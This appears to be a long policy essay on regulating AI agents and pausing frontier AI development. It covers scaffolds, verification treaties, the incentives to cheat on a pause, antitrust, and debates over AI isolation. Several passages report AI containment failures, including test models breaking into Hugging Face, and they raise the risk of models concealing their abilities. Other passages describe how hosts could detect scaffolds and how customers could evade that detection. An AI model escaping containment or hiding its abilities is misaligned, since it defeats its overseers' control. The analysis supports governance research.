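If a country avoids these problems by permitting only models that answer questions, a customer who buys access to one can still turn it into an agent with about twenty lines of ordinary code. The code sends the model a goal, such as booking the cheapest train to Lyon, along with a list of commands that the customer's computer can run and a question about which to run next. It runs the command given in the answer, adds the result to the text and repeats the question until the model answers that the task is finished. Throughout this process, the model only answers questions, perhaps forty of them.

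Who has broken the law depends on what exactly the law restricts.

| What the law restricts | Who has broken it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Probably nobody | A ban on models that people could easily convert would cover nearly every capable model |
| The scaffold | The customer, and perhaps whoever published the code | Loops and commands are part of ordinary programming |
| The product | Nobody, since the customer did not sell the agent | It leaves private agents alone |
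| The use | The customer | Officials would seldom find out |

In its sponsors' early summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covered systems that someone could easily modify, which shows how a law might hold a model's developer responsible. Such a rule might affect few companies if it applied to superintelligence, but it would affect almost all of them if it applied to agents. Any model that can follow instructions and write a command can run in a loop as an agent, even if some do so badly.

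Restricting scaffolds would face the same legal and practical problems as the encryption controls did. A scaffold is also far shorter than PGP, so a customer who lost one could rewrite it in an afternoon or ask the permitted model to write it.

Osmond and Jego discuss a similar case under the EU AI Act, which divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. They find no clear rule for who is responsible for the result when a deployer puts somebody else's open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a live database. This slightly overstates the gap, because Article 25 makes a deployer take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes "high-risk", for example by using a general model to screen job applicants. But an agent that books trains is not high-risk under the Act, so the gap remains for most everyday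 agents.

A ban on selling agents would be the easiest of the four to apply. It would remove agents from the app stores and office software where most people find them, though it would not stop a customer from building one with twenty lines of code. The ban would therefore do much to slow the spread of agents, but it might do very little to prevent a catastrophe that one agent could cause.

### What a regulator could inspect

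If a company hosts its own model, inspectors could check whether it sells an agent, whether its servers run code or browse the web for customers, and whether it trains the model on long tasks with tools. They could also search usage records for scaffolds, which are recognizable because each request repeats the previous ones with a new result added, and the requests arrive faster than a person could type them. Hosts can already detect some misuse. Anthropic, for example, detected accounts that were distilling Claude, though only after those accounts had collected millions of answers.

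Inspectors could not see what happens to an answer on the customer's computer. The same requests might come from an agent that repairs software by itself or from a programmer who reads each suggestion and pastes it in. A customer who wanted to hide a scaffold could slow it down or spread its requests over several accounts. Closer monitoring would also mean officials, or companies acting for them, reading many private conversations.

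The host could make agents less effective without having to judge which customers are running them. It could limit how many requests an account sends in an hour, or stop training the model to produce commands that software can run. These measures would frustrate some honest customers.

Regulators' best opportunity to restrict an open-weight model is before its release, when they could test it and forbid the developer to train it for tool use. After release, other people can train it for tool use and run it without leaving records at any company. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which many users rent from cloud providers that officials could inspect. Smaller models run on a good personal computer, so officials enforcing a rule against private agents would have to rely on informers, seizures and chance discoveries.

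### Rifles and conversion parts

Legislatures regulate some functions that people can add to a legal object with a small change. In the United States, a semi-automatic rifle, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, is generally legal. A machine gun fires repeatedly "by a single function of the trigger", and since 1986 federal law has banned civilians from owning newly made ones. A small part can turn some legal rifles and pistols into machine guns, so the law counts the part itself as a machine gun if its maker designed it solely for conversion. Someone can go to prison for possessing the part even if they never fitted it to a gun.

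The boundary is still disputed. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to push the trigger against the shooter's finger repeatedly, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. The government banned bump stocks after a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the ban 6–3 because the trigger still moves for every shot. A tool-only law would lead to similar arguments, such as whether a click on "continue" counts as a human decision.

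Enforcement has been imperfect too. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives recovered 5,454 conversion devices from 2017 to 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years, and people can now make some with a 3D printer. The law is still useful because it keeps the devices out of gun shops and gives police a clear charge when they find one.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the part that does the converting. A conversion device for a pistol has no other use, so owning one is good evidence of what the owner intends. The part that turns a model into an agent can be a loop that runs commands, which most programmers have written for one of its thousands of innocent uses. Lawmakers could single out software sold expressly to turn models into agents, but its makers would soon avoid the law by describing the software as something else.

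### Rules for particular actions

Lawmakers can regulate what an agent does without defining what an agent is. Stock trading is an example, because programs have placed orders without human approval for decades. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to American exchanges to check orders automatically against financial limits before sending them. The rule applies whether a person or a program chose the trade. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls and did not have to prove that the software was autonomous.

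Other rules require a person to make certain decisions. Under a California law that took effect in 2025, health insurers may not use software alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. Illinois went further that year and barred AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for paperwork. Regulators in these fields already license the professionals and can examine patients' files, so they do not have to search private computers for scaffolds.

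European judges have also dealt with a tool whose advice everyone follows. EU privacy law restricts important decisions made by automated means alone. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court looked at how people used the score, which would also be a sensible approach to an oracle whose owner carries out all its instructions.

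Payment companies, banks and email providers could enforce similar rules for agents on the internet. A bank could require its customer to approve any transfer over a set amount, whatever software requested it. OpenAI's wallet for agents already depends on a special payment credential, through which the payment system could apply such limits.

These narrower rules would be much easier to enforce than a general ban, but they would not achieve what Bengio and Aguirre intended. They would restrict agents that use normal channels, such as asking a bank for approval, but not agents that break into computers. They would also miss agents that developers use only internally. A developer that uses thousands of agents to improve its next model moves no money and treats no patients, so a rule for that activity would have to apply inside the company, and inspectors would need access to its training systems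 and its records of what the agents did.

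## Proposals to pause AI development

If a law paused the training of new models, officials would not have to define an agent or search private computers for scaffolds. The law would apply to only a handful of developers, but each would have to give up its next model. Between 2023 and 2026, calls for a pause spread from outside critics to the heads of the leading companies, and most of the requests became more modest.

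### From an ignored letter to a request for an option

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer stopped. Gizmodo names Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk among the signatories. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

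Even people who feared AI found the request for a six-month pause too weak. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, hosted a debate about pausing. According to the blog summary *Pause For Thought*, the organizers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway, so the companies could have complied without giving anything up.

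In October 2025 a new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The proposed ban went further than the letter's demand because it had no end date, but it would have left the companies free to train models short of superintelligence.

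Anthropic then became the first frontier developer to ask for a way to pause, four months after dropping its promise to pause alone. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of frontier models because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic did not ask anyone to stop yet. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did too and each could verify that the others had, and it promised to research how to verify this. OpenAI argued for a different approach in a report published the day before, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, but it called for an international AI watchdog that same month.

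The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. Its signatories asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and gives an early count, by which almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

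Some critics, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the statement was still too timid. Soares complained that it was "softpedaling" a danger that many experts consider a threat to civilization. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentioned would be any use against a machine that was rapidly improving itself. The Washington think tank IFP was more favorable. It found evidence of rapid progress toward automated AI research, thought the consequences were less well understood, and concluded that some preparation was justified.

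### Why skeptics expect a pause to erode

A pause could fail even if no government openly withdrew from it. If every country with large data centers banned training above a fixed level, each could still get ahead by continuing in secret, and its lead would be bigger the more faithfully the others complied. Officials would grant exceptions, perhaps for medicine or defense, and developers would learn to fit their projects into them. Researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, so forbidden training would need fewer chips every year and become harder for inspectors to find. Governments would also tire of the pause, because voters notice lost products and falling share prices but not a catastrophe that never happens. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July 2026.

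These pressures reinforce one another. As cheating becomes easier, each government trusts the others less and has a better excuse for making exceptions of its own.

The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, which Milton Mueller helped found, argues that governments would not trust one another enough to pause AI development or let rivals inspect their most advanced computers. It also says that even if governments detected a violation, they could not force a country as large as China or the United States to comply, and that a pause that worked would require worldwide surveillance of computing. The group says it learned from trying to set up a neutral body to identify the sources of cyberattacks that getting rival countries to commit is much harder than knowing what to build.

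In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks a pause is "structurally unlikely". He objects that Anthropic described a pause without saying what conditions would have to be met to end it. He also argues that nuclear arms control is a poor precedent, because it managed the deployment of weapons and never paused research in physics. This slightly overstates the contrast, since arms control also limited development. The 1963 test ban stopped most nuclear powers from testing bombs in the atmosphere, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. But he is right that no arms treaty required governments to halt the main product of a fast-growing civilian industry.

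In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted how a pause would go wrong. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries outside the agreement, and the least cautious researchers would move to companies there. Legal laboratories would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building smaller models that used their parameters more efficiently. As countries outside the agreement caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow until governments lifted it all at once. Part of this has since happened under a different restriction, when Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import.

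David Manheim, who wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator for new frontier models, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their goals. He cited the limited spread of nuclear weapons and the bans on CFCs and human cloning. Other participants thought the leading developer should stop just before AI became dangerous and use its lead over its rivals to do safety research. A developer two years ahead, for example, could stop for slightly less than two years. This kind of pause needs no treaty, but the developer has to know how close the danger is and how far behind its rivals are.

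Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned that a temporary pause might never end, and noted that other supposedly temporary bans had become permanent. The history of restriction gives some support to both this fear and the opposite one, that a pause would erode. Amazon extended its one-year ban on police use of facial recognition indefinitely, while the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic after 18 days. Both restrictions suited whoever had the power to end them. A pause on AI would face more pressure than either, since it would take away something that companies, customers and armies all want.

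### The fear of a sudden catch-up

Some opponents accept that developers might comply with a pause but think it would still do harm, because of *overhang*. Chips would keep improving during a pause on training. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and safety researchers would face a far more capable system without having studied the ones in between.

Suppose a pause lasts five years and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. At the end, the same budget buys 1.4^5, or about 5.4 times as much. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the effective increase is

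5.4 × 3^5 ≈ 1,300.

Better methods account for most of the jump in this example. A pause that also stopped the relevant research would leave an overhang of only about 5.4.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, it rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress paused again. The graph for optical cables fit the pattern better, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once.

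AI Impacts suggests several reasons why a technology rarely catches up after a pause. Governments seldom remove a restriction completely. In 1974, for example, biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the work under strict guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and the rules have remained stricter than before the pause. Investors and students also leave a field that governments might ban again. And AI developers buy so many of the most advanced chips that a pause would slow the improvement of chips too.

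This evidence lowers the probability of a sudden catch-up but does not come close to ruling it out. Most of the graphs contained no pause caused by outside events, so they could not have shown an overhang. AI Impacts also assumes that investors would lose interest during a ban, but AI already earns a lot of money, and companies could keep selling their existing models until the ban ended.

### A draft treaty

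MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is much stricter than anything the companies have asked for, and might last for decades. Its drafters would set these limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor it, and developers may use only listed methods |
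| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the proposed ban would prevent anyone from training a similar model, though people could keep using R1. The ban would thus apply even to training models well behind the frontier. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model.

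To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, power consumption, informers and spies, then track every new chip from the factory. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed this limit if they were in the same building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40% of their top speed, would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so training a banned model on one permitted cluster would be impractically slow. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could tell training from ordinary use.

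The drafters would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would help developers evade the limits, such as methods for training one model across many small sites. They call this ban regrettable but necessary, because more efficient methods would otherwise make the limits less effective. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council on which each has a veto. If someone discovered a much more efficient method, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to agree to keep them lower. This is a sensible response to fixed caps losing their effect as methods improve, but it depends on the United States and China agreeing every time.

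Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project by other means. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Belrose quoted this remark as a sign of where a pause might lead.

MIRI's draft loosely answers Hahn's question about when a pause should end. Possible conditions include a single AI project under worldwide monitoring and years of demonstrated success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. MIRI admits that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that secrets might leak. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with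 only China would probably gain a couple of years.

### Watching researchers

A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI paper from June 2026, lists 28 measures that might help. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

Eight of the measures concern secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informers and their families, or pay informers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives them 10 to 30% of the money it collects. They could also interview researchers, or pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Another twelve measures apply to companies that openly do related work. Inspectors could work inside these companies full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI system could search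 the companies' code for forbidden methods without showing the code to a person. The remaining measures concern how people use known chips and how to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

The most serious gap the paper acknowledges is that inspectors could miss a secret data center. Even a small one would be useful for AI research, because developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some of the measures for checking what chips are doing also need years of engineering, and a government could use the same tools to spy on its critics.

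Many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in larger ones, so researchers would eventually need to test them on larger clusters of chips, which are easier to detect. Only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people can now advance the frontier. The paper's guess is that criminalizing this research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. A pause could therefore slow research a great deal without catching every offender.

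That advantage shrinks as AI systems take over research, because a secret project then needs fewer people who might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that at least one reports it is

*p* = 1 − 0.99^*n*.

For 200 people this is 87%, but for ten people who leave most of the work to AI it is only about 10%.

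### When cheating pays

Leaving aside conscience and reputation, a developer gains by breaking an agreement if

*G* > *p* × *F*,

where *G* is what it gains by continuing in secret, *p* is the chance that others find out, and *F* is the penalty. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control has a similar structure, but it also takes account of what inspections reveal to a rival. Suppose that continuing in secret is worth $20 billion to a company.

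| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does continuing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses; its rival has promised nothing | Irrelevant | None | None | Yes |
| Agreement, no inspectors, ten people in the secret | 10% | $50 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Same, with a larger penalty | 10% | $250 billion | $25 billion | No |
| Same as the second row, but with inspectors who have a 40% chance of finding the chips | 46% | $50 billion | $23 billion | No |
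| Agreement, no inspectors, 200 people in the secret | 87% | $50 billion | $43 billion | No |

Verification and penalties can partly replace each other. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so if detection is unlikely, lawmakers would need penalties other than fines, such as prison for executives. The Internet Governance Project's objection also fits this model. If nobody can punish a large country for breaking the agreement, the penalty *F* is little more than the loss of the agreement, because the other countries would start training again.

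A pause by one company fails the test because its rivals can continue openly without breaking any promise, so better detection would not help. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in June, saying that a pause by one company would change which company was ahead but would not start the wider discussion it thought was missing.

The example also shows how an agreement can weaken even if its terms stay the same. Suppose better methods let the secret project run on fewer chips, so the inspectors' chance of finding them drops from 40% to 10%. The overall chance of detection then falls from 46% to about 19%, and the expected penalty falls to $9 billion, which makes continuing in secret profitable again.

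All this depends on how large *G* is. A government that believed the project might kill its own citizens would put the gain far below $20 billion, and possibly below zero. Much of the dispute over pauses is about how governments will judge this gain. Advocates expect leaders to accept intrusive inspections once they understand the danger, while skeptics expect leaders to keep seeing AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power.

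### Acting before the option disappears

A pause may also become harder to arrange the longer governments wait. In August 2026, MIRI's Peter Barnett described 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judged that four would be fairly easy to reverse, including the political influence of AI companies and a refusal to accept inspections. He judged that six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them.

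The other five would be almost impossible to undo. They include new methods that make training much cheaper, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer could delete such a model but could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because the weights of even the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors would then have to monitor every small cluster able to run the model, as well as the large clusters that train new models.

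Barnett recommends measures that would prepare for a pause without starting one. Governments would trace existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, require developers to report what their models can do, and fund research into monitoring chips. These steps would cost much less than a pause, and many of them would help enforce export controls even if no pause followed. Skeptics can fairly reply that a working system for tracking chips would not make governments willing to use it.

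### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to arrange a slowdown among themselves face a legal problem. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying customers across the country.

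Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but should issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law.

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The hard part for the plaintiffs will be showing that four executives who publicly endorsed an essay had made an agreement, since companies may legally imitate one another without one. If the executives did agree, their good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, and refused to consider their argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

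The law gives companies much more freedom to ask the government to restrict them all than to agree on restrictions privately. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to such requests. The suit therefore poses little threat to a pause imposed by law, or to requests like "Pacing the Frontier". It makes a private agreement riskier, particularly one with the penalties needed in the defection example, because competitors who punish one another for working too fast look very much like a cartel.

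### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have endorsed a pause. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration restricted particular models in June 2026, but Trump's executive order that month made review voluntary. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, but he did not say that they agreed.

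Some American legislators have been more receptive. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed the employees' statement in August and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a halt. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged the laboratories to coordinate on pacing. Fifteen days later, the antitrust suit accused the companies of doing so.

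China has shown more interest in international institutions, but not in pausing AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. The next month the Chinese government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. A pause on new frontier models would not prevent that adoption, since people could keep using existing models. But China would be agreeing to stop while American companies were ahead.

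Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, a few days before its call. Hahn raised the same point and cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed engineers at the National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos for offensive hacking. Neither report shows that Anthropic was insincere, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a pause would mainly protect the company in the lead. Verification would not settle that suspicion, because the leader would stay ahead even if everyone complied.

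## Opposite conclusions drawn from the end of isolation

How a government judges a pause depends largely on how dangerous it expects future AI to be. The same question divides people who agree that developers abandoned isolation. Some conclude that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence can work. Others would focus on making society harder to damage, and some think people exaggerated the danger. Still others think the end of isolation reveals little because nobody campaigned for isolation.

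### "They won't"

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "They won't" to the question of whether developers can keep AI in a box. They recall that fifteen years earlier, skeptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Soares told The Spectator that some people would "gleefully" give a dangerous AI the tools it needed.

Yudkowsky concludes that voluntary restraint is nearly worthless. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if Google stopped its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. He thinks a national ban would fail too, because a superintelligence could kill people "just as easily from a datacenter in another country." He wants governments to put specialized AI chips under international supervision,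 as in his institute's draft treaty. He still thinks they should be willing to destroy an illegal data center, even in nuclear-armed North Korea. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he would call his book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and he considers any other result "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death."

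The end of isolation shows that companies will not give up a valuable product, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that they will refuse cheap precautions. Customers wanted agents, so keeping AI products offline would have meant lost sales. OpenAI has taken cheaper precautions, such as hiding card numbers from its shopping agents and, after two containment failures, barring internet access during training.

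The case for a ban depends on two factual claims, one of which is that superintelligence would probably be lethal. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. If safety methods kept working as models became far more capable, that would be evidence against the thesis. But Yudkowsky expects some methods to work on weaker systems and then fail on superhuman ones, so success on weaker systems would not reassure him much, and his claim is hard to refute in time for the refutation to matter.

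The other claim is that law can bind everyone able to build such a system, and Yudkowsky has changed his mind about this. In 2016, in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he did not see how any law could delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous." By 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wanted a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide." In April 2026 he described telling the drafters of a proposed national halt to data centers that it would not protect anyone from AI built abroad. They later added limits on chip exports. He was "amazed, awed, and a little humbled" that his words might have had an effect, and decided that politicians could be more sensible than he had believed.

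His proposal has also become more practical because frontier training depends on specialized chips. If developers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, his 2016 objection would apply again.

A ban would also fail if powerful governments accepted the danger and raced anyway. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks they would not race. The subtitle of Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) states that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true, but governments may not believe that their own AI could do so. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, the speaker presents precedents such as the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that governments have done similar things "to some extent".

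### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that companies or governments can keep powerful AI contained, but they recommend almost the opposite response. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform society because people and organizations adapt slowly.

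They call the prospect of "building a galaxy brain and then keeping it in a box" terrifying, but they do not expect anyone to build such a brain. They think AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI, so people could control it with ordinary methods. These include audits, automatic shut-offs and *least privilege*, which keeps a little of the old idea of isolation by giving a program access only to what it needs for its task.

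Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses and bans on open-weight models. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson suggested that AI might be dangerous enough for governments to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." Competitors can match a frontier model within months, so governments would need ever harsher rules to keep its abilities scarce. A breakthrough in cheap training could then defeat the rules, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defenses.

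They would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Hospitals, schools and power companies would use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and more organizations would pay outsiders who reported flaws. Companies that make DNA would screen orders better, and officials would track access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

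Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became important tools for defenders.

They also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market with just a letter.

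Their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium is right about the weights of a trained model but too strong for training, which still depends on scarce chips.

The strategy also depends on defenses improving at least as fast as dangerous abilities spread, and the evidence on this is mixed. Mozilla's paid engineers fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox within months. But across open-source software, the number of unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers rose from 1,499 in late May 2026 to 4,458 in early November, though some of the later reports were too recent for maintainers to have had a fair chance to fix them. If open-weight models learn to exploit such flaws before maintainers can clear the backlog, that will be strong evidence against relying on resilience.

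Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, that could count against their wider argument. A superhumanly persuasive AI, for example, would be much harder to control by ordinary means.

In 2026 they gave more weight to the possibility of sudden, very rapid progress, which would upset their framework. In their 2025 essay, they had rejected such scenarios and seen no need to plan for a more distant future. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself, though he was not very worried about it.

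In November the two founded a research organization, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. They wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that resilience "must become central", and planned regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They still prefer resilience but are now looking for evidence that could change their minds.

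### No catastrophe so far

Others draw the simpler lesson that companies connected their models to the internet and the world did not end. Many never argued the point and just lost interest. As the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) put it, "And then: we moved on." Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* suggested that people who feared AI were reconsidering partly because of "the lack of ill effects over the past year" despite constant new releases. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) made a scholarly version of the case by comparing extinction warnings with the record from 2023 to 2025.

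A few quiet years can rule out only a very high risk. If connected models had a constant yearly chance *r* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *t* years without one would be

(1 − *r*)^*t*.

Over four years, slightly longer than the time since OpenAI announced plugins, this probability is 6% if *r* is 50%, 41% if *r* is 20%, and 81% if *r* is 5%. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 50% but poor evidence against one of 5%, which would still be alarming.

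The calculation also depends on the risk staying constant, but the warnings were about systems far more capable than the first connected models. Yudkowsky accepts that current AIs are not deadly on the scale he fears. The years without a disaster do count against anyone who expected the chatbots of 2023 to cause one as soon as they went online.

Freethink also attributed the change of mood to disappointment with GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction strange, even though it had brought them new supporters. They asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's whole future.

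In July 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport later called OpenAI's conduct negligent and predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." His position is easier to defend than the claim that nothing has gone wrong, because he accepts that connected models cause harm and disputes only how much. But his prediction still depends on future harms resembling present ones. Evidence against it would include incidents that grow more severe faster than people can contain them, or a model that conceals its abilities until it can do great damage.

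### A campaign that nobody ran

Some contributors to online discussions of AI safety partly blame safety advocates for the end of isolation. They say Yudkowsky convinced technologists that a box could not hold a superintelligence, so the technologists did not bother with boxes, which then dismayed the advocates. They speculate that a strong campaign for isolation might have delayed connected chatbots by a year or two, or indefinitely. They also think an imperfect box is worth having. One compared it to chess, where a person who always loses to a computer can usually win if the computer starts without its queen and rooks.

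They seem to be right that nobody organized a major campaign. The 2023 open letter asked companies to stop training more powerful models, not to disconnect the ones they had. Some safety researchers opposed making isolation a norm. In an online debate about WebGPT, a researcher who had advised the team argued that keeping models offline made them much less useful for little gain in safety. He would rather have a weaker model with more access than a smarter one kept isolated, because a leak of the smarter model could be catastrophic.

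But a few people did ask for isolation. A critic in the same debate wanted OpenAI to set an example by boxing its models, and Max Tegmark complained in 2023 that companies had broken a rule against connecting AI to the internet. These were individual objections, and most came after companies had made the decisions.

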